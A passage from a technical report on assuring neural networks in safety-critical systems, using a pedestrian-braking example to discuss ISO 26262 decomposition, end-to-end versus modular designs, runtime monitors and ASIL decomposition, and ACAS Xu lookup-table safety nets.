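| A network inside one component | A network detects pedestrians, and programmed code tracks them and decides whether to brake | Everything except the detector |
| Several networks with programmed interfaces | One network detects pedestrians, another predicts where they will walk, and code passes a specified list from one to the other | The code between and around the networks |
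| An end-to-end network | One network turns camera images into a brake command | Only supporting code, such as the code that runs the layers |

In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) argue for something like the third design. To manage the missing specification, they suggest breaking machine-learning components into a hierarchy of smaller algorithms with smaller tasks. Each network then has a narrower requirement and its own tests, but engineers still can't refine that requirement further.

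### The decision gate

Salay and Czarnecki want engineers to justify using a network. They propose that ISO 26262 require a "decision gate" at the start of software development. For each safety requirement, the team would assess whether a programmed component could acceptably implement it. If so, the team would have to program that component instead of using a network.

The main criterion is whether engineers can specify the requirement completely. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" meets it, because radar and lidar (a laser scanner) measure distances directly and conventional signal processing can do the rest. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" does not, because nobody can list necessary and sufficient conditions for being a pedestrian. When a network fails a test and needs repair, Salay and Czarnecki have the team ask again whether programmed code could do the job.

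The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because "obstacle" is a term that Spanfelner and colleagues struggled to define. A geometric definition, such as "anything that reflects the laser from more than 20 centimetres above the road", avoids the difficulty. This definition is complete, but it includes spray from a lorry and a drifting plastic bag.

The gate could also exclude networks that are relatively easy to assure. For example, a strict assessor would tell Collins Aerospace to keep the algorithm that its altitude network replaces. That algorithm needs a lot of computation, and whether this makes it unacceptable depends on how the assessor interprets "acceptably".

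### Shrinking the network's share

A network need not implement all of a requirement that fails the gate. Salay and Czarnecki describe two ways to reduce the network's share, but both can make the car brake when it shouldn't. This is a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because the braking system's second safety goal is to avoid needless hard braking.

One way to limit what the network implements is to split the component. If a component detects both obstacles and pedestrians, programmers can write the obstacle detection themselves and use the network only for pedestrians. If the car brakes when either part signals, the number of times it brakes needlessly is the sum of the two parts' false alarms, minus those that coincide. If it braked only when both parts signaled, it would brake needlessly less often, but it would miss a pedestrian whenever either part did.

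The other way is to strengthen the requirement until engineers can specify it completely. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that brakes for all obstacles in its path also brakes for all pedestrians, and the car needs no network to do this. However, it can brake needlessly far more often. In the running example, encounters that need braking occur once in 1,000 hours. Suppose that bags, spray and other harmless things appear in the car's path once in 10 hours (an invented figure). The car would then brake needlessly 100 times for each time it braked for a pedestrian.

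Programmers could restrict braking to the last moment, when fewer harmless things are still in the way, but the car would then hit some pedestrians at a higher speed. The 10-metre range is also a constraint, because a car that brakes at 8 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay can stop within that distance only from about 37 km/h or less. A faster car needs a longer range, where low obstacles are harder to distinguish from the road surface.

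Salay and Czarnecki accept the stronger requirement for avoiding pedestrians, but not when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, because it then has to know which one is a person. They also point out that only some of a network's outputs may matter for safety. If the car brakes for every box the detector draws, whatever its label, the team can develop the labelling with less rigour.

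### The recommendation against end-to-end networks

At the other extreme, one network implements the whole system, an idea older than most of the standards. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes ALVINN, a road-following system from 1989. A camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a smaller grid of laser distances fed 29 hidden units, and 46 output units indicated how sharply to turn.

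Salay and colleagues recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end use of neural networks, because such use is incompatible with the standard's assumption of a stable hierarchy of components. This recommendation is milder than a ban. In their later work on amending the standard's clauses, they assumed that networks implement individual components, so a team with an end-to-end network cannot rely on those amendments.

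In the braking system, the requirement "report every pedestrian in the car's path" would disappear, because no component would report pedestrians. The team could not break the safety goal "brake in time" into smaller requirements within the software. If the car hit the test dummy, the log would contain images and a brake command, but no intermediate output to show whether the network had overlooked the dummy or misjudged its distance.

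Salay and colleagues also object that an end-to-end network can need an exponentially larger training set. They base this on a short theoretical paper by two researchers at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems.

### How many examples a decomposition saves

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) compares a single network with a system of modules that each have a clear meaning. The modules may themselves be networks, so the argument supports the second and third designs in the table as much as the first. Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to obtain, with a chosen confidence, a system whose probability of failure is at most ε. The paper's proofs mostly concern the easier task of checking a finished system.

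Suppose a system fails with probability 2ε, twice the limit. On average, testers need 1/(2ε) examples to see one failure. With far fewer, they can't distinguish this system from one that meets the limit. For the braking system, ε is 1e-4 per encounter, so they need 5,000 encounters. At 1e-3 encounters per hour, that takes 5 million hours of driving, and testers would need several times as long to reach a confident verdict.

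A modular system lets testers collect evidence from ordinary driving. Call the event that the detector misses a pedestrian z1, and the event that the pedestrian is in a dangerous position z2. The probability that both happen is:

P(z1 and z2) = P(z2) × P(z1 | z2)

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then assume that P(z1 | z2) ≤ P(z1), meaning that the detector is no more likely to miss road users in danger than road users in general. Testers can therefore count misses among all pedestrians in view, including those on the pavement. If the camera sees 100 pedestrians an hour (another invented figure), it sees 5,000 in 50 hours, so testers no longer need 5 million hours.

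A second assumption saves more. Suppose a hazardous miss requires both a camera and a radar to miss the pedestrian. The paper calls one event c-approximately independent of another if the other makes it at most c times as likely. Then:

P(both miss) ≤ c × P(camera misses) × P(radar misses)

If each sensor misses one encounter in 100 and c is 1, both miss one in 10,000, which just meets the limit. Testers then only have to check each sensor against a limit of 1e-2, and a sensor with twice that miss rate fails about once in 50 encounters. The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of such events, T. In the paper's example, three events with a probability of about 1e-6 each, and c = 1.1, give a bound of about 1.3e-18.

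Both savings depend on assumptions that are hard to check. The paper argues that vehicles in dangerous positions are close and therefore easy to detect, while rare types of vehicle are more likely to be at the side of the road. This is less convincing for pedestrians, because someone who steps out from behind a parked van is close but partly hidden and visible only briefly. If the detector misses such people ten times as often as it misses people on the pavement, results from the pavement understate the danger by a factor of ten.

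Similarly, if darkness affects the camera and the radar together so that c is 10, they jointly miss one encounter in 1,000, ten times the limit. Testers would again need thousands of encounters to confirm directly that the joint rate is 1e-4, the effort that the decomposition was supposed to save.

The paper bounds the system's failure probability by twice the sum of the modules' failure probabilities plus the probability that the system fails although every module works. It also assumes that this last term is close to zero, and gives a tyre explosion as an example of such a failure. But the term also includes every danger for which nobody created a module, such as a fallen tree, and testers need about 1/ε examples to measure it.

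The argument therefore shows that engineers' sound prior knowledge can replace a great deal of training data, but not that every end-to-end network needs exponentially more data. Later theoretical results on models that produce a sequence of steps are mixed. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) restates a theorem that, for some tasks, a learner that sees only final answers needs a number of examples proportional to the number of steps, which is a substantial but not exponential increase.

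*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025), on the other hand, constructs a task where learning a single step takes many examples but learning the result of two steps takes none, because the result is the same whichever version of the step is correct. According to *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), no single measure of complexity can identify all the tasks for which the number of examples grows more slowly than the number of steps. None of these papers is about driving.

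### What a programmed interface discards

Supporters of end-to-end networks argue that information is lost whenever engineers define an interface. Kapse gives the example of an object detector that outputs only a box and a label, leaving out context that could improve later decisions. The braking component would receive a pedestrian's position but no information that she was looking at her phone.

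Uncertainty is also easily lost between components. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian only when its score exceeds 0.5, and it scores the same dark shape at 0.45 in three consecutive images. The tracking component receives nothing, although a cautious driver would already have slowed down. Engineers can fix this by passing on the scores as well, but then they must specify what a score means and what the tracking component may infer from it.

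In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, says the company abandoned its modular design although it was easier to debug. He calls the interface between perception and planning ill-defined and "very lossy", but his main reason is that programmers find it hard to write down what people want from a driver. One of his examples is a car that moves briefly into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. The right choice is obvious to a person who can see that the road is clear, but it is hard to write a formula for weighing the splash against the risk.

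This reason is weaker for emergency braking, because the car must brake for a pedestrian in its path whatever the passengers prefer. Elluswamy also says that a single network has a predictable response time, whereas code with many branches may not. A network that implements only one component also has this advantage.

A module can also pass its errors on to the next. Kapse describes a misread traffic light that leads to a wrong path and then a collision. Training the detector and the planner together, called joint training, can reduce this problem. Engineers who train a detector alone usually penalise a missed pedestrian on a distant pavement as much as one in front of the car. In joint training, they measure the loss at the final output, such as the braking, and propagate its gradient back through the planner to the detector's weights. The detector then improves most where its mistakes affect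 the driving, and the planner learns to allow for the mistakes that remain.

It is hard to say how much this improves safety. Kapse lists the lack of standardised benchmarks for fair comparison as one of the field's open problems. He applied twelve yes-or-no criteria to ten systems built between 1989 and 2023, and his recommended architecture matched the developers' choice, at least in part, in seven cases. This comparison tests whether his criteria predict what developers choose, but it does not measure which design crashes less.

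Other published scores also need careful interpretation. Elluswamy warns that a network can look "amazing" when developers compare its outputs with recorded human driving, but still drive poorly once its own actions determine what happens next. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters in 2026 that end-to-end models should be faster to develop and deploy, but that he would not call either technology safer.

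### Architectures on the road in 2025 and 2026

The developers are the main source of information about the software their cars run, and each has a product to sell. The descriptions below are company claims unless another source is named.

"End-to-end" has more than one meaning. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a review, applies the term to jointly trained perception, mapping, prediction and planning modules. Such a system can have recognisable parts, unlike a single network that maps images directly to steering.

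Tesla's design is the closest to a single network. According to Elluswamy, it takes in camera images and other sensor data and outputs the next action, with no explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries in between. Engineers can prompt the same network to output objects, traffic lights, a three-dimensional map of occupied space, or a plain-language explanation of a decision. Tesla uses these outputs for training and debugging. Elluswamy says they also give some guarantees about safety, but that in the car only the control actions matter.

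Wayve, a British company that sells its system to carmakers, also uses one end-to-end network. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast interview from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, that the architecture has to be functionally safe and support a safety case. But he thinks that combining a learned system with a rule-based one often gives "the worst of both worlds". He also considers it naive to expect engineers to trace an intelligent machine's action to a single line of code, which conflicts with the traceability that ISO 26262 requires.

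Shirouzu reports that Wayve's system produces a "safety map" of the traffic situation and identifies safe paths, but doesn't describe any separate component that enforces them. Nissan plans to use the system in a van in Japan by March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but said it was difficult to see how it makes decisions.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in the United States. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the early industry's separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights became unmaintainable at scale. The company now uses fewer, larger models, but rejects a pure end-to-end design as a black box. Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of Waymo's onboard software, also argues against such a design in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*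 (2026), because even the best models still hallucinate and a car cannot retry after an error.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which one part combines camera, lidar and radar data and another interprets unusual scenes. Both pass their results to a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. The parts communicate through embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training, and Waymo can train the whole model jointly. The model also outputs objects and road features in a readable form, which Waymo uses to validate the driving while the car is moving.

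A separate validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can stop the car from following it. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so an assessor would have to ask which of its parts are programmed and which are learned.

NVIDIA sells carmakers DRIVE AV, software that runs an end-to-end system alongside what its product page calls a "safety-certified perception and planning stack". In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, according to NVIDIA, the end-to-end system does the core driving, and the classical system adds redundancy and safety guardrails. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* describes the same pairing for a future robotaxi. The classical system is a form of independent fallback channel and keeps the conventional division between perception and planning, but this does not divide the end-to-end system into software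 units.

Waymo and NVIDIA combine end-to-end training with a separate check, while Tesla and Wayve rely mainly on one network. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers have. Even if that figure is accurate, it compares Waymo with human drivers, so it doesn't show which architecture is safer.

### When the planner can bypass the object list

A developer whose network outputs a list of pedestrians might tell an assessor that the network has an interface between perception and planning. Whether this is true in the sense of the standard depends on how the planner gets its information. Let x be the camera image, L the list of pedestrians, e an embedding and u the brake command. There are three possible arrangements:

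- **The planner uses only the list.** The detector computes L from x, and the planner computes u from L.
- **The planner ignores the list.** The network computes e from x, then computes both L and u from e.
- **The planner uses both.** The network computes u from L and e together.

An engineer can distinguish the three arrangements by deleting a pedestrian from L in a simulation while leaving the image unchanged. In the first arrangement, the car no longer brakes for that person, while in the second it brakes exactly as before. In the third, the result depends on what the planner learned to take from e.

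Hierarchical decomposition requires a planner that relies only on the detector's object list. Engineers can then test the detector against the list it should produce, test the planner with handwritten lists, and combine the results. If the planner ignores the list, the list's accuracy does not show whether the car will brake. The list may still help an engineer find a fault, but it is then a diagnostic output, not an interface between perception and planning. Tesla's object outputs, as Elluswamy describes them, are diagnostic in this sense. If the planner uses both the list and other information, evidence about the list covers only part of what the planner relies on.

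The list can be an interface to a separate checker that blocks any path that would hit someone on the list. Because the checker depends on the list, the team can write a requirement for the list. Waymo's use of readable objects for validation appears to work this way. However, the list and the proposed path may come from the same embedding, e. If the network loses a pedestrian before computing e, he is missing from the list and the planner doesn't avoid him, so the checker approves the path. Only a checker with another source of information about the road could catch that miss.

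Joint training can weaken even the first arrangement. If engineers train the detector and the planner together, the detector may draw slightly larger boxes around people it is unsure about, because the planner has learned to brake earlier for large boxes. Box sizes in the list would then also indicate uncertainty, which no specification mentions, and a new detector with more accurate boxes could make the braking worse. Engineers could no longer develop either part independently, so neither would count as a software unit.

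To keep a real interface between the detector and the planner, the braking team can train the detector only against labeled pedestrians, freeze it, and give the planner only the list in its specified format, but this gives up the benefits of joint training. If the team wants those benefits, or lets the planner use embeddings, it has to treat the detector and the planner as a single component. The lowest-level requirement it can then write and test is that this component brakes in time, and the limit of 1e-4 misses per encounter applies to the two parts together.

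## Placing monitors and redundant channels around the network

A team can also leave the network as it is and assign the safety requirement to other parts of the system, which engineers can break down into software units. Collins Aerospace's slide deck *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the aim as keeping any surprising behavior by a learned component from affecting safety. Engineers can add a monitor that switches to a fallback, limit the network's output, or build a redundant channel that does the same job by other means.

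### A monitor with a fallback

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the network's inputs or outputs during operation and triggers a safe response when a check fails. The best-known design with such a monitor is the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system in normal conditions, while a simpler, verified controller stands by. A verified decision module monitors the system's state and switches control to the simple controller before the complex one can do harm. The Boeing 777 similarly pairs a sophisticated primary flight controller with a secondary one that uses an older design based on the 747's.

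The standards organisation ASTM turned this idea into an aircraft standard, F3269. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the kind of evidence that DO-178C requires. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues helped to revise the standard's architecture and explain it in *ASTM F3269*. The table applies this architecture to the braking system, assuming that the car also has a radar.

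| Part in F3269 | What it does | In the braking system |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the main work without sufficient assurance | The camera network, with the code that tracks pedestrians and requests braking |
| Input manager | Checks data before the other assured parts use it | Code that compares the radar's readings with the wheel-speed sensors |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects a response | Code that compares the distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance the car needs to stop |
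| Switch | Passes on one of the available outputs | Code that sends a single request to the brakes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system in a safe state | Full braking |

Take a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², it needs this distance to stop:

13.9 × 0.3 + 13.9² / (2 × 8) = 16.2 metres

The monitor repeats this calculation many times a second using the current speed. If an obstacle in the car's path comes closer than 16.2 metres plus a safety margin, and the network has not output a braking command, the monitor selects full braking. Programmers can specify, review and test every step without knowing why the network failed to respond.

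F3269 requires the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to have the assurance level that the complex function would have needed. The network's difficulties with specification and traceability then matter less, but the team has to develop everything around it with full rigour. Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a coverage analysis, which checks that every condition in which the complex function operates has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, engineers must develop it or forbid operation in that condition. For example, if the radar cannot measure distances reliably in a tunnel, the team has to find another sensor for tunnels or switch the function off there.

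Retraining also becomes easier to manage. ASTM intends to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. A team that retrains its detector to recognise wheelchair users could keep the evidence for the monitor, but would still have to check that the new network doesn't trigger the fallback too often.

The original Simplex design also needs a fallback controller that engineers have verified in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes this requirement. The fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands that should bring the system to safety, and the decision module checks the sequence during operation. If the sequence passes, the module stores it to use if a later one fails. Both controllers can then be opaque, but the decision module needs a trustworthy model of what each command will do. For the braking system, that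 model would have to include the pedestrian's movements.

### A limit on the output

An output limiter is simpler than a monitor with a fallback. The network stays in control, and a few lines of code keep its output within fixed bounds. In the braking system, a limiter would mainly help meet the second safety goal, which is to avoid needless hard braking.

Suppose the code ends a braking request after 0.5 seconds unless the radar confirms an obstacle. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², a false detection can then slow it by at most 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h. Engineers can verify this limit without knowing anything about the network, and can choose it based on what a following driver can cope with.

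The limiter makes braking worse when the network is right and the radar is wrong. A car initially travelling at 50 km/h would still be moving at about 36 km/h when the code released the brakes in front of a real pedestrian. A limiter also can't correct a hazardous miss, because it permits the network to request no braking. To detect the miss, the code would need independent evidence that someone was in the road.

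### Sharing a requirement under ISO 26262

A redundant channel can supply that evidence. In the braking system, a camera channel containing the network and a radar channel containing only programmed code could each request braking, and the car would brake if either did. The team could then use ASIL decomposition to develop the channels at lower integrity levels. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that this requires each channel's requirement to achieve the safety goal by itself.

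No Magic, a maker of engineering software, lists the permitted splits for ASIL D and C in its documentation, and the standard continues the pattern for B and A:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| ASIL C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| ASIL B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| ASIL A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the original level. B(D), for example, marks a requirement implemented at ASIL B that came from an ASIL D safety goal. Engineers can split some requirements again, such as C(D) into B(D) + A(D).

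The elements that implement the two requirements must be sufficiently independent, or both requirements keep the original ASIL. To establish independence, engineers do a dependent failure analysis (ISO, 2018). They look for a single cause that could disable both channels, such as the failure of a shared power supply, and for ways a failure in one channel could spread to the other. For the braking system, they would also have to consider heavy rain, a parked van that hides a pedestrian from both sensors, and a tracking component that both channels use.

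*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), which draws on its authors' experience of helping to develop the standard, explains that the rule deals with systematic failures, such as design mistakes, and was not meant to relax the requirements for random hardware failures. A split into B(D) + B(D) therefore doesn't certify any miss rate, though engineers sometimes treat the splits as arithmetic with failure rates. The calculations below use the illustrative figures from the braking example.

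If the braking goal had ASIL D, splitting it into B(D) + B(D) would not free the network from the clauses on software units. These also apply at ASIL B, so the camera channel would still need a unit design and traceability. Only D(D) + QM(D), with the network on the QM side, would free the network from these clauses. The radar channel must then satisfy the safety goal at ASIL D without the camera, so a team that could build it would not need the network for safety. The team might still want the network for smoother driving, because the camera can recognise a pedestrian earlier, which lets the car brake gently.

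### How shared misses reduce the benefit

Two channels that each miss 1 encounter in 100 just meet the limit of 1e-4 if their misses are independent. If the misses are correlated, the joint miss rate is:

P(both) = p1p2 + r·sqrt(p1(1-p1)p2(1-p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the miss rates of the channels, and r is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the joint rate under independence, and the second is the covariance, which measures how much more often the misses coincide. With p1 = p2 = 0.01 and r = 0.1:

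P(both) = 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099 = 0.00109

This is about 1.09e-3, eleven times the limit. A correlation of 0.1 means that when the camera channel misses a pedestrian, the radar channel also misses her in about 11% of cases instead of 1%. To meet the limit at this correlation, each channel could miss only about 1 encounter in 1,000. A single channel working alone could miss only 1 in 10,000, so adding the second relaxes the requirement on each by a factor of about ten, compared with a hundred if the channels failed independently.

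The channels don't need a common defect for this to happen. Suppose 5% of encounters happen in darkness and rain, and each channel misses 15% of pedestrians in those conditions and 0.26% elsewhere. Even if their misses are independent within each of the two conditions, both channels miss the pedestrian in about 0.11% of all encounters, because the difficult conditions affect them at the same time. Each channel still misses only about 1% overall, so testing the channels separately would not reveal the problem.

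Separately written programs also fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran them on a million random inputs. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. This result undermines the claim that separate teams are enough to make failures independent, although it does not give a value of r for a camera and a radar.

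Neural networks show a similar pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared image classifiers picture by picture and found that networks with different architectures tended to make mistakes on the same pictures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A second camera network is therefore a weak form of redundancy. Radar works on a different physical principle, so its errors are probably less correlated with the camera network's, but the team would have to measure the correlation in conditions where both sensors perform poorly.

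Salay and Czarnecki suggest that diversity can come from different kinds of model or from different training data. In their example of an ensemble, engineers train several kinds of model on the same pedestrian images and let them vote. If those images contain no wheelchair users, all the models have the same gap. Majority voting also misses more pedestrians than letting any single channel trigger the brakes. If three independent models each miss the pedestrian in 1 encounter in 100, at least two miss in about 3 encounters in 10,000, which is three times the limit.

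### Redundancy inside a single network

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* proposes putting the redundant channels inside a single transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of its input to combine. Each type of sensor data gets its own encoder, which turns the data into a list of numbers. A shared part of the network then fuses the lists, and decoders produce outputs such as bounding boxes or driving commands. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder should still supply useful information. The paper compares this arrangement to redundant subsystems under ASIL decomposition.

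The paper presents a concept without experiments and leaves verifying independence to future work. The proposal also has problems that experiments wouldn't fix. All the encoders send their results to the same fusion stage, so an error there affects the results from every sensor. Joint training could also cause the fusion stage to ignore the lidar whenever the camera data appears reliable.

The implementation the paper describes weakens the separation further. It projects the lidar points onto the camera's image plane and aligns the resulting depth map with the camera picture. A single vision transformer then processes the combined data. Wrong calibration between the sensors corrupts the data before it reaches any encoder. An assessor could not accept the branches as independent elements on this basis, although the design may well make perception more robust.

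### Networks backed by a table

Containment works much better when engineers already know the right answer for every input. Aircraft collision avoidance comes close to this. Airliners carry TCAS II, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend, but often gives unnecessary alerts. Its planned successor is the ACAS X family, which includes ACAS Xa, a direct replacement for TCAS II, and ACAS Xu, a version for unmanned aircraft that can also recommend turns.

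Engineers compute the advice in advance by modeling an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends on the current one, the chosen action and chance. They calculate a score for every possible advisory in every situation and store the scores in lookup tables. In flight, the system looks up its situation about once a second and selects the advisory with the best score.

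The tables are too large for current aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes, and the memory needed for a heavily reduced version at 4 GiB or more. A recent flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers therefore proposed replacing the tables with neural networks, which can reproduce most of the advice in a few megabytes. But these networks can still give wrong advice, such as a turn towards the other aircraft.

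In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) combined a neural network with a lookup table. They divided the possible situations into boxes, each covering a small range of distances, bearings and headings. For each box, a verification program found every advisory the network could give inside it. If the table would not give one of those advisories in that box, they stored the corresponding part of the table. In flight, a check module determines whether the aircraft's situation lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table; otherwise, it uses the network.

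This is close to a Simplex architecture, but the engineers know before take-off where the network is wrong, so the monitor only has to detect when the aircraft is in one of those situations. The engineers checked 304,000 boxes for horizontal advice with both aircraft at fixed speeds. A box passes if the network gives any of the table's advisories for that box, and in 13% of boxes the table gives more than one.

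Christensen and colleagues call their version of this design a Safety Net and tested it on two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every point in the tables and stored each point where a network gave the wrong advisory. They also trained and tested the networks on the same data, which would be a serious mistake in most machine-learning projects but is acceptable here because the table contains every situation the networks will have to handle.

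| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined systems match the table at every point and answer in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation. A poorly trained network would need a longer list of corrections, but the combined system would still agree with the specification. An assessor can therefore rely on a complete check instead of an estimated error rate.

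The guarantee holds only at the points of the table. In flight, the system rounds the aircraft's situation to the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolate between points. HCAS uses 41 values for the bearing of the other aircraft. If evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. The boxes of Damour and colleagues cover the space between points, but they require formal verification, which takes far longer than running the network.

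The memory saving is also less impressive than the comparison with 4 GiB suggests, because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than ACAS X. HCAS has about 2.2 million situations and VCAS about 36.5 million. A plain list with one byte for the correct advisory in each situation would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. That is less than the published Safety Nets take, and it requires no network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, smaller than the plain list. They also warn that their sizes don't predict those of a certified ACAS X. At full scale, each ACAS Xu network would have to cover around 1.2 billion situations, so compression would matter more, but the list of corrections would probably also grow.

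The pedestrian detector cannot use a Safety Net because no table gives the right answer for every possible camera image. Such a table would be a complete specification, which the detector lacks.

### Where containment fails

A monitor has to detect danger without relying on the network. This is practical for many aircraft functions because a few measurements define the dangerous states. In one example from Nagarajan and colleagues, the German Aerospace Center keeps an unmanned cargo aircraft away from populated areas with a geofence, a boundary on a map. The monitor needs only the aircraft's position. But a monitor that checks whether the network has missed a pedestrian has to detect the pedestrian itself. A second network could do this, but it would have the same four failures as the first. Radar code can detect an obstacle, but it would also brake for harmless ones.

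Monitors that examine the network's output have a similar gap. Salay and Czarnecki adapt Simplex by having the network output a confidence level. When confidence is low, a programmed rule takes over and treats any object less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall as a pedestrian. This helps with doubtful detections, but a network can be wrong with high confidence, and a pedestrian it misses completely may leave no low-confidence detection to trigger the rule. Their runtime check against a partial specification can reject a pedestrian who appears to be four metres tall, but it can't detect one for whom the network drew no box.

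False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose the camera delivers 10 images a second and the monitor wrongly rejects one image in 10,000. It then checks 36,000 images an hour and triggers an average of 3.6 false alarms, whereas braking is necessary only once in 1,000 hours. If the false rejections are independent and the monitor waits for three in a row before it acts, false alarms almost disappear. But neighbouring images look alike, so a shadow that causes one false rejection will probably cause another in the next image, and the real improvement will be smaller.

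Waiting for three images also delays the response by 0.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 2.8 metres in that time. If the monitor's threshold leaves no margin for the delay, the car hits the pedestrian at 24 km/h despite full braking. F3269 treats timing as part of the design. Nagarajan and colleagues want engineers to set the threshold according to what the recovery function can still achieve, and to prevent chattering, which is rapid switching between the complex function and the fallback.

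Some systems have no safe fallback. An airliner, unlike the cargo aircraft, cannot end its flight over empty land. A car can stop, but braking hard with a lorry close behind creates the other hazard in the example, and a driverless car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger. ASTM allows a person to be the recovery function, and another of the standard's examples, a machine-learning autopilot, uses the pilot as a second backup. This can work at altitude, where a pilot may have time to respond. But an emergency brake has to act when the driver has not responded, so handing control back to the driver would defeat its purpose.

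### Whether containment may lower the network's level

ASTM's practice places the fewest demands on the contained network. Developers may use a complex function without the evidence DO-178C usually requires, if the assured parts around it meet the required level. ASTM wrote the practice mainly for unmanned aircraft and says only that it may apply to some aspects of manned aircraft.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is more cautious and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, does not lower the assurance level of a machine-learning component merely because the component is part of a larger system. The component must meet its assigned level in full, and the agency will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning constituents contain no items at level A or B. The US Federal Aviation Administration likewise gave the altitude network from Collins Aerospace no relief for being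 a sub-component, though that network only had to meet DAL D.

The European position does not directly contradict ISO 26262. Under ASIL decomposition, too, being part of a larger system is not enough to lower a network's level, because there must be an independent element that can meet the safety goal without the network. As Bezzecchi and colleagues report it, the European position leaves open whether an independent monitor could justify a lower initial level for the network. An aircraft team would have to settle this with the agency before choosing its architecture, because a monitor cannot make the project acceptable if the network still has level A or B.

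The braking team works under ISO 26262, so it can propose a split. But it has to show that the radar channel brakes in time for pedestrians wherever the function operates, and that rain, hidden pedestrians or shared software will not disable both channels at once. If the assessor rejects the claim of independence, the network's requirement returns to its original ASIL, along with all the clauses the network could not meet.

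## Writing safety requirements for a network that has no sub-components

The pedestrian detector needs its own written requirements, whether or not a radar channel shares its task. The braking team's lowest-level requirement so far is "Report every pedestrian in the car's path", and the team can't divide it further because the network has no parts to assign the pieces to. Salay and Czarnecki suggest making it more precise instead. Under their proposed amendment to clause 6.4.1 of ISO 26262, the safety requirements for a machine-learning component would include requirements on the training and testing data and the strongest partial specification that engineers can write. Reviewers would also have to check that the two together adequately cover the inputs the component may receive.

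The strongest partial specification leaves the network the least to learn. A formula can rule out wrong answers for every image the camera could take, whereas even a million labelled images specify what the detector should do only for those images.

### Constraints that engineers can write down

Let F be the detector and I an image. In the first and last rows of the table, the output F(I) is a list of boxes; in the others, it is a yes or no answer to "does the image show a pedestrian?" The symbol ⇒ means "implies", and each formula must hold for every image. Several of the examples come from Salay and Czarnecki.

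| Constraint | Formula | Example for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition and postcondition | pre(I) ⇒ post(I, F(I)) | If the camera reports no fault, every box lies inside the image |
| Sufficient condition | S(I) ⇒ F(I) = yes | If the image shows an upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected, the answer is yes |
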